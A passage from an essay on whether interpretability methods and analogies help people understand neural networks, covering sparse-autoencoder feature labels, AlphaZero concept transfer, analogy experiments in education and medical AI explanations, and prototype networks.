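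Mahner and colleagues then checked the names in three ways. They made heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to a dimension, generated new images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered the colour, shape or background of existing photographs. All three checks largely supported the names.

The names seemed less accurate when the researchers compared each human dimension with the most similar one from the network. A few pairs correlated as highly as 0.80, but the correlations fell steadily after that. Even the well-matched pairs differed. On the network's "animal" dimension, some photographs of animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. A dimension for string also included things that weren't like string. The explanation "The network finds these two pictures similar because both show animals" would therefore be true of many pairs,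 but someone who used it to predict how the network handles a picture of an empty cage would be wrong.

This result is useful because researchers normally rely on checks such as the first three, which start with the photographs that fit the name best or with images made to fit it. The exceptions appeared only when someone looked for photographs on which the human and network dimensions disagree. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets for which people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, so comparing their choices would not have revealed the difference either.

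VGG-16 is an old network, but four others in the study also relied more on appearance than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. This fits an earlier finding by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, that a vision network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people's similarity judgements, while its training data and training goal had a much larger effect. The networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects. An explanation that uses familiar concepts can therefore describe some parts of a network better than others.

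### More features than units

An explanation of a single answer has to refer to something that was active in the network when it produced that answer. Individual units are poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern across several units.

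Suppose that a network has only two units, whose activations may be negative, and has to represent three properties of a photograph. It could use these patterns:

- red crown: (1, 0)
- bark: (−0.5, 0.87)
- water: (−0.5, −0.87)

Later units detect a property by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the property's pattern and adding the products. If a photograph has only a red crown, the activations are (1, 0), and the totals are 1 for red and −0.5 each for bark and water. Replacing negative totals with zero leaves the right answer. If the photograph also has bark, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the totals for red and bark are both 0.5, so the network still detects both but underestimates them. If it has all three properties, the patterns cancel out and both activations are zero. Superposition works only if few features are present at once, as in most text and photographs.

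A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the patterns again. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large sample of the first network's activations. One half, the encoder, turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of which is zero. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common version of the quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average over the sample:

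‖*h* − (*b* + *Dz*)‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. Each column of *D* is the pattern for one feature, and *b* is a fixed starting point. The second part, Ω(*z*), penalizes having too much of *z* active, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. In the two-unit example, a perfect autoencoder would learn the three patterns and describe (0.5, 0.87) as red at strength 1 plus bark at strength 1. No other combination of one or two of these features would produce the same activations.

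The formula doesn't reward features for being understandable to people, so their meaning has to come from labels, and there are too many features to label by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the 32 layers of a small Llama model, and Anthropic has trained one with about 34 million. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and score each label by how well it predicts the feature's activity in new passages, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their network's units. Ronge and colleagues point out that such a label is based only on what activates the feature, not on what the feature does to the output.

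### Evidence that the labels fit

Ronge and colleagues first confirmed that the method can work. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee", "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents. To test whether the feature affected the output, they amplified it while the model continued "My favorite drink is", and the model's answer changed from a margarita to coffee. More abstract labels passed similar checks, including one for regret and mourning. Amplifying that feature made the model write a sad story after "The best thing that ever happened to me was".

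Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether features make sense to people even without labels. They showed a judge four passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked the judge to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Human judges were right 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the four passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for only one in seven.

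That is well above chance, but the test covered just 56 features of a very small language model, and the judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. People with less experience of reading feature activations might do worse. The intruders were also easier to spot than closely related passages would have been, because they came from passages that activated other features and usually had nothing to do with the feature in question.

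### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin". They asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. A feature labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

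In both cases the feature is real, in that changing it has a sensible effect, but its label is wrong. The "coffee" feature seems to represent the letters "coff", which language models often process as a single piece of text. A user who read "the model was thinking about coffee" would probably notice the error beside a sentence about a coffin, but not beside one about breakfast.

Other labels were wrong in less obvious ways. A feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A feature labelled as dangerous or influential exposure was also active in passages about exposure in photography. A feature labelled as climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all pieces of text.

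Labels also failed to distinguish features from one another. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer, with labels that mentioned topics such as cafés, culture and wine. For each feature, they chose ten expressions that fit its label better than the other four labels. After adjusting for differences in scale, the feature with the matching label responded most in only two of the five cases. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and changed the output in different ways.

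Ronge and colleagues picked these examples, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of labels are wrong. But they show that a label can be convincing, fit the passages it was based on and still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly rate support from selected passages as weak evidence for a label, and correct predictions about new passages as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, researchers have to test near misses, such as "coffin" for "coffee", and show that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The survey also mentions a test by McCann of whether a label fits unrelated features equally well. A label that does reveals little about its feature.

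### Features that miss their own concept

A label that is right whenever a feature is active can also mislead, because the feature is often inactive on text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They didn't use labels, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score.

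Most of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1 responded to more than half of the new passages. But 82 did not, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages weren't the problem, Tian and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of those that had failed to activate the features. The judges found 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that did activate the features.

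Only about 6 per cent of the well-labelled features had this fault, but Tian and colleagues had excluded almost four-fifths of their original 10,000 features because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They warn that these exclusions may have favoured simpler features. They also found that sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger, although researchers build larger ones to get more specific features.

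One known cause is *absorption*. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the penalty on active features favours using only the algebra feature for a passage about algebra, leaving the mathematics feature inactive even though algebra is mathematics. Similarly, in a hypothetical bird classifier, the "red crown" feature might be inactive for a red-crowned woodpecker because a more specific feature for woodpecker crowns is active instead. A user would conclude that the network hadn't detected the crown and predict the wrong answer, even though the "red crown" label is correct whenever that feature is active.

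### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A high label score does not by itself show that a network has learned the concept in the label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after replacing those weights with random numbers. They had another language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels. The scores were similar for trained and random weights in the larger models, but the smallest model scored better with trained weights.

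This is probably because the text itself already has a structure that people recognise. A language model first turns each piece of text, such as "coffee", into a list of numbers, which is the same every time. Random multiplications scramble the list but leave a pattern that reappears whenever the word does. "The word 'coffee'" is an accurate label for this pattern, even though the network has learned nothing about coffee. When Heap and colleagues instead used fresh random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no list reappeared, the label scores fell almost to chance.

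In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore show that the usual scores can't distinguish a concept from a recurring word, not that trained networks lack concepts. They recommend comparing every result with a random network.

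Some of the apparent success could also come from the autoencoder itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether autoencoders do better than random baselines. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. This shows how much of a label's success would remain if the autoencoder had learned less, while randomising the language model shows how much comes from the text.

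This evidence supports a modest version of premise 3. Some features of trained networks correspond closely to familiar concepts, respond to them in several languages and change the output in line with their labels. But a feature's label is a hypothesis, and the score that usually comes with it is weak evidence that the label is correct.

### Concepts that people have no word for

Better labelling could fix bad labels unless networks use concepts that people lack, in which case even the best label in ordinary words will be wrong. The "animal" dimension in VGG-16 may be an example. Perhaps it accurately represents some visual property that most animals share with cages and mesh, rather than poorly representing the concept of an animal.

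Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. They propose to solve it with new words, some for human concepts that people want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

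They demonstrated the idea by adding words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can be a convenient way to control a model's behaviour. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration covers the easier half of the proposal. People would still have to learn what a word for a machine concept means.

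Some networks may have no neat concepts to name. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked best, and the researchers trained others conventionally to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network could open or close the mouth, whereas changing one weight in the conventionally trained version tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

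Kumar and colleagues call the conventional networks' representations *fractured*, because they split what should be one concept into unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because they mix things that should be separate. They hypothesize that large models may have the same fault. If so, "it moved the mouth" could describe a network's output perfectly while nothing inside the network corresponded to a mouth. However, the evidence comes from tiny networks that each learned one picture. Reusing one representation of a mouth is more useful in a network that handles millions of pictures, and the multilingual coffee feature suggests that some language models do reuse concepts. How common fractured representations are in large models is an open question.

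### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack but could learn. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of its concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

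They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find candidates, they looked for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position from lines it had rejected. Most directions found this way would be useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to another machine. After training on positions that illustrated the concept, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. Second, the concept had to be new, which they tested by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for the direction better than activations from human games did.

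Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, without help. Next they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the final stage than in the first, having learned from examples without a verbal definition of any concept.

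The study is the best evidence so far that people can learn a concept that originated in a machine. But it had only four players and a limited number of positions, so some of the improvement could be due to chance or to differences in how hard the positions were. The grandmasters might also have learned a more general lesson, such as to take AlphaZero's odd-looking moves seriously, rather than the particular concepts. To rule this out, researchers could teach one group of players a concept and another group an unrelated one, then test both on the same positions. Because the study filtered concepts for teachability, it also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

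Paulo and Belrose's intruder test gives a little more support to learning by example. They consider a feature understandable if a person can tell from examples which new passages will activate it, even if nobody can sum it up in words. People recognise styles of music that they can't define in much the same way. By this standard, the dimension that groups animals with cages and mesh might become intuitive to somebody who had seen enough photographs.

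To understand a model, a person has to recognise its concepts and know what the model does with them. The grandmasters came closer to this, since they had to find AlphaZero's move, not just recognise the kind of position. But they could draw on decades of chess experience. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan has nothing comparable, and is unlikely to study dozens of other applications before reading the explanation.

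## Do analogies help people understand a model?

Most people who receive a decision from an AI model have nothing like a grandmaster's experience, but they know a lot about ordinary things, and an analogy is supposed to let them use that knowledge. Premise 1 of the argument depends on whether they can use it, and premise 4 also requires them to reach correct conclusions about the model. Psychologists have some evidence that analogies shape how people reason about science, but an experiment with AI decisions had disappointing results.

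### Objects and relations

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people think in terms of objects from the first months of life. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as when one solid object seems to pass through another, or when something disappears behind one screen and reappears from behind a second without crossing the gap. Spelke infers that infants already expect objects to hold together, move along unbroken paths and block one another. She calls this *core knowledge*, and thinks that later learning builds on it and on similar early systems for actions, number and space. Core knowledge may explain why people find objects easy to think about, but it doesn't show that objects are the right terms for describing a network, where several features can occupy the same units at once, unlike solid objects, which can't share the same space.

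Analogies depend more on relations than on objects. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) explains the theory of structure mapping by comparing a hydrogen atom to the solar system. The solar system is the *base*, which people already know, and the atom is the *target*. People first pair the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. They then carry over relations between things, such as "attracts" and "revolves around", but not attributes of single things, such as "yellow", so the analogy doesn't require the nucleus to be yellow.

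People don't carry over every relation. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people are more likely to apply "more massive than" to the atom. Mass helps to explain which body revolves around the other, while heat has no part in that explanation. Gentner and Gentner call this preference for connected relations *systematicity*. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are relations between things in the base, and a higher-order relation *R*′ such as "causes" links them, people tend to carry over the whole system:

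*R*′(*R*₁(*b*₁, *b*₂), *R*₂(*b*₂, *b*₁)) → *R*′(*R*₁(*t*₁, *t*₂), *R*₂(*t*₂, *t*₁))

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the sun and a planet, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the nucleus and the electron, and the arrow means "suggests". If the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve, the nucleus's attraction should cause the electron to revolve.

Once people have matched the relations in an analogy, they use the source to fill in what is missing from the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, a survey of the field, calls the results *candidate inferences* because they may be false. A careful person checks that each inference fits the mapping and doesn't contradict what they know about the target. Newcomers to AI rarely know enough about the target to make the second check.

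An analogy could compare the woodpecker classifier to a set of scales. Each unit of red is a 1.5-kilogram block, each unit of bark is a 0.1-kilogram block, and a bell rings if the total is above 2 kilograms. For the usual photograph, two red blocks and three bark blocks go on the scales, and the bell rings. A reader can work out that it would still ring without the bark blocks but not without the red ones, and both inferences are true of the classifier.

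People rarely think of such analogies unprompted. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a situation that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also shared superficial details with the film, 70 per cent of them used the film as an analogy. When it shared mainly the underlying relations, 30 per cent did. A birdwatcher comes to mind as an analogy for a bird classifier because both deal with birds, but that isn't evidence that they work alike. Scales are a less obvious analogy, but they match the classifier's arithmetic.

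### Flowing water and moving crowds

Gentner and Gentner tested whether analogies affect how people reason or only the words they use, since people might say that electricity "flows" without thinking of water when they reason about it. They used two common analogies that make different problems easy. In the water analogy, a battery is a raised tank, voltage is water pressure, current is the rate of flow, and a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd analogy, current is a crowd pushing along a corridor, and a resistor is a barrier with a gate in it.

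Both analogies fit Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*, where *I* is the current, *V* the voltage and *R* the resistance. Suppose that a battery supplies 6 volts and a resistor has a resistance of 3 ohms, so the current is 2 amps. The effect of a second battery or resistor depends on whether it comes after the first one (in series) or sits beside it (in parallel):

| Circuit | Current | Water analogy | Crowd analogy |
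|---|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 2 amps | One tank, one narrow pipe | One gate |
| Two batteries in series | 4 amps | One tank on top of the other, so twice the pressure | No clear counterpart |
| Two batteries in parallel | 2 amps | Tanks side by side, so the same pressure | No clear counterpart |
| Two resistors in series | 1 amp | Two narrow pipes in a row | Two gates in a row |
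| Two resistors in parallel | 4 amps | Two narrow pipes side by side, which people easily mistake for two obstacles | Two gates side by side, so twice as many get through |

A beginner who assumes that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less will be right when the batteries or resistors are in series, but wrong when they are in parallel. Gentner and Gentner predicted that people who thought of electricity as flowing water would do better on questions about batteries, and that people who thought of it as a moving crowd would do better on questions about resistors.

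In their first experiment, 36 students with little knowledge of physics compared the current in each circuit with the current in the simple one, then described how they had thought about electricity. Seven had consistently thought of flowing water and understood how water behaves, and eight had consistently thought of moving objects. These two groups' results followed the predicted pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The analysis left out more than half the students, and those it included had chosen their own analogies, so students who already understood resistors might have chosen the crowd analogy for that reason. Gentner and Gentner report the difference in pattern as statistically significant, but their test statistic, *F*(1, 13) = 4.53, is slightly below the usual threshold of 4.67.

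In the second experiment, five other students learned the analogy with water tanks, six learned the one with water pumps, and seven learned the one with a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. When asked about parallel resistors, the mouse group said the current would be at least as great as with one resistor 93 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the two water groups together. This scoring was generous, since the current is actually greater. When the students marked the current on a scale, 71 per cent of the mouse group's answers showed an increase, compared with 50 per cent for pumps and 40 per cent for tanks. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance.

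Contrary to the prediction, students who had learned about tanks were no better at questions about parallel batteries than the others. When Gentner and Gentner asked them about the tanks themselves, they answered only 35 per cent of the questions about flow correctly. Many didn't realise that stacking two tanks raises the pressure while putting them side by side doesn't, so they couldn't apply that knowledge to batteries.

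The experiments modestly support the idea that people reason with analogies. In one interview, a person predicted less current through parallel resistors while thinking of pipes, then quickly reached the right answer after switching to a crowd. The failure with the tanks may be the more useful result for premise 1. People can find a base familiar even when they misunderstand it, and they will then carry their mistakes over to the target.

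### Analogies in the classroom

Language models can now write analogies for any subject on request. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, tested some of them in a Chinese high school. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write three analogies for each of ten physics and biology concepts. Even after they revised their instructions, only 16 of the 30 analogies were free of errors. They then tested students on two concepts from each subject, using 20 multiple-choice questions on material the students hadn't yet learned. All the students had textbook explanations, and half also had the analogies.

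Among the 44 students who completed the test, those with analogies scored higher in biology (p = .042) but not in physics. Some students suggested that the physics explanations were short enough to understand without help. The quality of the analogies could also explain the difference. Both biology analogies were correct, while one physics analogy confused the roles of its objects by comparing neutrons to both a knife and seeds. The other physics analogy was correct but required students to imagine something that doesn't exist.

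The analogies made students more confident in both subjects, even though the students did no better in physics. Confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated in both groups, so how well students felt they understood was a poor guide to whether the analogy had helped.

Even a correct analogy could mislead by leaving something out. The textbook explained that some immune cells recognise an invader and that others, called plasma cells, release antibodies against it. The analogy covered the antibodies but not which cells recognise the invader. On one question about this, the group with analogies scored 27 percentage points lower, and some students wrongly answered that plasma cells recognise the invader. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

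Shao and colleagues also asked a physics teacher and a biology teacher to use generated analogies with one class for a week and teach another class as usual. The teachers rejected more than half of the analogies they received and changed several others. The physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a screen, which he thought students knew better. He reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20 per cent higher on a homework assignment. The analogies may not have caused the difference, because there was only one class on each side and the teachers reported the results themselves. The teachers could also correct an analogy before using it and watch whether students followed, which a written explanation can't do.

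### Explaining a decision by comparing differences

These studies concern analogies for electricity and cells, whereas an analogy for an AI decision has to convey why a model gave a particular answer. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) proposes a way to build one from the model's training data. Its example is a system that sorts mathematics journals into categories A\*, A, B or C using five measures, including citations and the number of articles a year.

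Suppose the editor of journal *d* asks why it is in category C and not B. Showing her a similar journal in category C might not satisfy her, because she may feel that hers is slightly better. Hüllermeier would show her three other journals: *a* in category A, and *b* and *c* in category B. Journal *a* differs from *b* in much the same way as *c* differs from *d*. Since that difference separates an A journal from a B journal, it can also separate a B journal from a C journal. He writes this as *a* : *b* :: *c* : *d*, meaning "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*".

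To measure how good the analogy is, he puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates for each one

*v* = 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)|

If the two differences have opposite signs, *v* is 0. Journal *d* scores 0.04 for number of articles. If the other journals scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, the differences would be 0.20 and 0.21, and *v* would be 0.99. The strength of the analogy is the average of *v* over all five measures. In Hüllermeier's example, which uses real journals, it is about 0.98.

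The explanation could help the editor see how large a difference must be to matter. It is also an unusually pure use of structure mapping, because *d* needn't closely resemble any of the other journals. Hüllermeier counts this as an advantage, since there are far more sets of three journals than close neighbours.

But with so many analogies, it is easier to find one that suits any answer. His data contain 172 journals, so there are nearly five million ways to fill the places of *a*, *b* and *c* for a given *d*. Some strong analogies may point to a different category, and the editor won't see them unless somebody shows them to her. Hüllermeier also lets people use the method with models that don't reason by analogy. The analogy then describes a pattern in the data and may be no more faithful than "it saw a red crown" was for the classifier that relied on bark. One could test the analogy by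 changing *c*'s measures by the same amounts and checking whether the model moves *c* from B to C. Hüllermeier calls his evidence anecdotal and leaves a study with users to future work.

### Unicorns and beaks

*It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) proposes verbal analogies for people who don't know the concepts a model uses. Its example is a model that diagnoses prostate cancer from "cribriform and fused glands", a phrase that means nothing to most patients. The paper compares recognising the cancer from these glands to recognising a unicorn from its horn. A patient still won't know what the glands are, but will know that they are strong evidence of the cancer.

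To produce such analogies cheaply, He and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers, who wrote 600. Half explained how foods indicate whether a meal is high in calories, and the others explained how objects indicate what kind of room a photograph shows. The workers filled in templates for different strengths of evidence, such as "is definitely a sign of" or "can seldom be found in".

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the research, reports that five experts with some knowledge of machine learning judged about half of the analogies. They made 358 usable assessments. In 198 of these the analogy was factually correct, and in another 49 it would have been correct with its terms swapped. The correct analogies averaged 3.23 out of 5 for helpfulness. Experts rated an analogy as more helpful if they also thought it was simple or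 that its relation matched the original well. This fits structure mapping, but the same expert gave all the ratings for an analogy, so a generally favourable opinion could have raised them together.

The experts often disagreed. One analogy compared lemons, which are seldom found in high-calorie food, to hair, which is irrelevant to recognising a human. Two experts gave it 5 for helpfulness, two gave it 1 and one gave it 2. Even people who know what an analogy is meant to explain can disagree about whether it helps, so a single analogy is unlikely to suit every user.

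### The skin cancer experiment

In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues also tested whether analogies improve people's decisions. They asked 280 online participants, most of whom knew nothing about skin cancer, to judge whether the skin lesions in 14 photographs were malignant or benign. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI was right about 10 of the 14 (71 per cent), while people working without it in a pilot study had been right 59 per cent of the time.

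The AI based its answers on eight medical concepts, such as a blue-whitish veil or streaks. Some of the original names gave away what they indicated, such as "irregular streaks", so the researchers replaced these with names like "Streaks – type 1". They divided the participants into five groups:

- *Control*: the AI's answer with no explanation.
- *Concept*: a list such as "absence of Streaks – type 1: strong evidence".
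- *Importance*: a plain statement of how each concept counts, such as that Streaks – type 1 is definitely a sign of malignancy, so its absence suggests a benign lesion.
- *Analogy*: the same plain statement, followed by a comparison such as "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird."
- *On request*: the plain statement, with an analogy if the participant clicked a button.

Afterwards, every group except the control group had to pick out the concepts that indicate malignant lesions and those that indicate benign ones. He and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if somebody picks all the right concepts and no wrong ones.

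| | Control | Concept | Importance | Analogy | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 62 |
| Concepts learned (F1) | – | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on all 14 photographs | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy after initially disagreeing with the AI | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Switched when the AI was right | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
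| Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The differences in concepts learned were not statistically significant (p = .616). Participants given analogies did no better overall than the other groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

When participants initially disagreed with the AI, those who read only the plain statement ended up right 65 per cent of the time, significantly more often than those who also read an analogy. Adding analogies therefore seems to have done some harm. He and colleagues suggest that participants found the analogies implausible and so trusted the AI less. That is possible, but participants' ratings of how helpful the analogies were did not correlate significantly with how much they relied on the AI.

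Only 39.1 per cent of the participants who could see analogies found them helpful. The figure was 24.5 per cent when the analogies always appeared and 51.6 per cent when participants could ask for them. Participants most often complained that they couldn't connect the comparison with the medical concept, and one wrote that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet".

The importance group's higher accuracy doesn't show that plain statements helped people understand the AI better. People in this group switched to the AI's answer in 70 per cent of the cases where the AI was right, but kept their own answer in only 35 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Switching at random 70 per cent of the time would have given almost the same results, 70 and 30 per cent. By the paper's figures for each photograph, the AI was right in about 73 per cent of the initial disagreements, so switching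 more often would by itself have raised people's accuracy.

He and colleagues therefore warn that the plain statement may have caused over-reliance, where people follow the AI even when it is wrong. The evidence for this is weak, since the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they resisted wrong advice (p = .187), and the control group resisted it even less often. But none of the groups was very good at telling right advice from wrong, which appropriate reliance requires.

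### What the analogies left out

The test of concepts learned was unlikely to detect a benefit from these analogies. Participants had to identify which diagnosis each concept supports, and the plain statement already gave them that information. The beak analogy added only an illustration of how *strong* the evidence was, which the test didn't measure. No group learned much either. The four groups scored between 0.52 and 0.58, while someone who picked four of the eight concepts at random for each diagnosis would score about 0.51 on average.

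The analogies also had little to do with the model. He and colleagues selected 37 good ones from their collection and sorted them by strength of evidence. For each concept, a computer then drew one at random from those of matching strength. The beak could therefore appear with streaks, a veil or any other concept that counted as strong evidence. Each photograph came with four to seven explanations, so a participant in the analogy group would have read 56 to 98 comparisons, many of them more than once, and some people found this tiresome.

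In terms of structure mapping, each analogy carried over a single relation, "is a sign of", with no system of relations around it. The beak analogy also suggests a wrong inference, because a beak practically settles that an animal is a bird, whatever else you notice about it. The AI in the study multiplied each concept's score by a weight and added up the products, so several weaker signs could outweigh a strong one. The word "definitely" in the plain statement was misleading in the same way, and the beak made the mistake more vivid. He and colleagues acknowledge that their analogies explained only how relevant each concept was, and that analogies can express more complex relations.

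They also point out that an analogy based on an unfaithful explanation will be unfaithful too, and may mislead more people because it is easier to accept. A better analogy wouldn't solve that problem.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding stock comparisons to an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether an analogy based on the model's own structure would help. The scales analogy would suit this AI well because the AI's last step was a weighted sum. It would show people how the concepts combine, which a list of items such as beaks and unicorns can't do, but it wouldn't show how the AI detected those concepts.

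A fair test would give one group a plain list of the weights, a second group the scales analogy, and a third an equally vivid analogy with the wrong structure, such as a checklist on which one definite sign decides the answer. All three groups would then predict the AI's answers for new lesions, including some where several weak signs outweigh a strong one. If the analogy's structure helps, the second group should do best on those lesions and the third worst. If vividness is what matters, the second and third groups should feel equally well informed, but only the second group's predictions would be accurate enough to justify that confidence.

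## Are explanations by similar parts and past cases faithful, and can people use them?

The AI in the skin cancer study did not use the beaks and unicorns in its calculation. A *prototype network* is designed to avoid this fault by showing people the comparisons it uses to classify a photograph. It compares parts of the photograph with *prototypes*, which are stored parts of training photographs. An explanation such as "This crown looks like the crown in that photograph" therefore describes a step in the network's calculation.

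### From patches to a score

Most prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They trained it to distinguish 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The early layers of an ordinary image network turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers, which stands for one patch of the photograph.
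2. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total, and each is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance *d*² between every prototype and every cell by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the products. The species with the highest total is the answer.

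The formula for the third step is

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

where *ε* is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Suppose *ε* is 0.0001. A near patch with *d*² = 0.01 scores log(1.01/0.0101), or about 4.6. A far patch with *d*² = 4 scores log(5/4.0001), or about 0.22, so the near patch counts roughly twenty times as much. A patch identical to the prototype would score about 9.2.

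Training rewards the network for right answers and for each photograph that has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species, and training pushes its weights for other species towards zero. At first the prototypes are lists of numbers that match no particular picture, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest list from a training photograph of the same species. This gives every prototype a picture that people can look at.

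In one example, ProtoPNet scored a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker 6.499 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 for similarity to a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, the two matches would add about 10.9 to the woodpecker total. ProtoPNet identified between 76 and 80 per cent of birds correctly, depending on which image network supplied its early layers. Using prototypes never reduced accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points, and it increased accuracy with two of the six image networks.

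### What the design guarantees

Chen and colleagues stress that their explanations "are actually used during classification". This is true, at least of the arithmetic. If the head had scored zero, the woodpecker total would have been lower by exactly the head's weighted score. LIME offers no such guarantee, because it fits a second model to the original model's outputs.

But the design doesn't guarantee that the two parts scored highly because they look alike, or that the score came from what is inside the rectangles, because the layers that produce the lists of numbers are still opaque. People will naturally conclude both, since they see two photographs with a rectangle around part of each, and not the arithmetic.

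### Heads on stomachs

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested whether this holds in both directions.

To find patches that the network rates as similar but people don't, the researchers took a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They altered the pixel values by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for people to see. The prototype then matched the bird's stomach even better than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species. They repeated this on 200 photographs, trying to move any one of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place. They succeeded with 99.5 per cent of the photographs for one version of ProtoPNet and 93 per cent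 for another.

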